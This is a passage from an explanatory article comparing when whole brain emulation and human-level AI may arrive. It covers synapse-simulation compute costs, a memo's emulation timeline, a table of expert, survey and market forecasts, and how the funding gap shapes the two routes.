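Researchers could instead simulate the molecules in a synapse, but with current methods one simulated measurement would take between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took an amount of computation within that range. At its projected peak speed, the Colossus 2 supercomputer would take between three months and 23 years to run a million simulated measurements. The actual time would be longer, because such simulations couldn't reach that speed.

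These jobs have to happen largely in order, because researchers would want a working mouse emulation before they destroyed a human brain. The memo estimates that a human emulation would take six months from the arrival of advanced AI if everything succeeds the first time and somebody spends about $10 billion on equipment, but it considers more than a year more likely.

Even the longer estimate looks optimistic because it assumes superintelligent AI, which would remove almost every obstacle except the physical ones. AI that only matched human ability would help less. Testing could also add months. The author thinks an emulation might run at up to five times human speed, so checking that it still learned normally after a simulated year would take at least ten weeks, and the test would have to start again after any correction.

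### The forecasts side by side

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) estimates when emulation will become available by drawing many random combinations of assumptions and recording the date each one gives. The median date is 2064, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, which adds that researchers tend to expect some other kind of human-level AI first.

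Schons thinks readers of his January 2026 essay could live to see a human emulation. He expects it to behave indistinguishably from a living brain and says it must have synapses that change. But the memo interprets his forecast as being about something easier, a generic brain with fixed synapses. A copy that could keep learning might therefore take longer.

For human-level AI by any route, Sarma and colleagues collected several kinds of forecast in early 2026:

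| Source of forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 2014 | The technology for whole brain emulation exists | Median 2064 |
| Schons, 2026 | Emulation of a fruit fly or fish larva | Possibly within years |
| Schons, 2026 | Emulation of a human brain | Likely in the next few decades |
| AI researchers, as Bostrom reported in 2014 | AI does most human professions as well as a typical person | 50 percent chance by 2050 |
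| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
| The same 2023 survey | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |
| Prediction markets and models based on computing trends, early 2026 | Human-level AI, under various definitions | Central estimates in the 2030s |

The two answers from the 2023 survey are 69 years apart, although a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, which explains part of the gap. But Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. The dates are therefore too imprecise to show how many years separate the two routes.

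The sources agree more on which route will come first. Sandberg's date for brain emulation is 17 years after the survey's median date for AI outperforming people at every task, and decades after the dates from markets and computing models. It is earlier than 2116, the survey's median date for automating all labour, but emulations that cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour wouldn't automate all labour either. The memo predicts human-level AI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10, which is too soon for emulation at current funding levels.

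AI researchers have leaned this way for some time, though not unanimously. Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports that 46 percent of participants at conferences on general AI named whole brain emulation, while none of the most-cited AI researchers who answered did. Both groups knew more about AI than about brain scanning, and neither could have known how well language models would work.

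### How much of the lead money explains

The memo's author guesses that the fewer than 500 people working directly on emulation share tens of millions of dollars a year in funding. He projects about $3 billion over the next twenty years, an amount AI developers spend on research in a week or two. Because the funding gap is so large, AI's faster progress is poor evidence that emulation is inherently harder.

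More money would help some parts of emulation more than others. Imaging speeds up almost in proportion to the number of microscopes, and a larger budget would pay for more mouse brains and more recordings from living animals. It is less clear how quickly money could produce the learning rules, because changes in synapses are hard to observe. The memo's author thinks hundreds of billions of dollars would bring emulation meaningfully closer, but he doesn't expect anyone to spend that much before human-level AI arrives.

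The funding gap is also partly a result of AI's success. Three researchers trained AlexNet on two graphics cards in 2012, and the large budgets came later, as the programs became useful. A language model that gets many things wrong can still draft a letter, so developers can sell it and use the income to train a better one. An emulation of half a mouse brain might interest a drug company, but it couldn't do office work. Emulation therefore needs patient funders for much longer, which would be a disadvantage even if the two routes were equally difficult.
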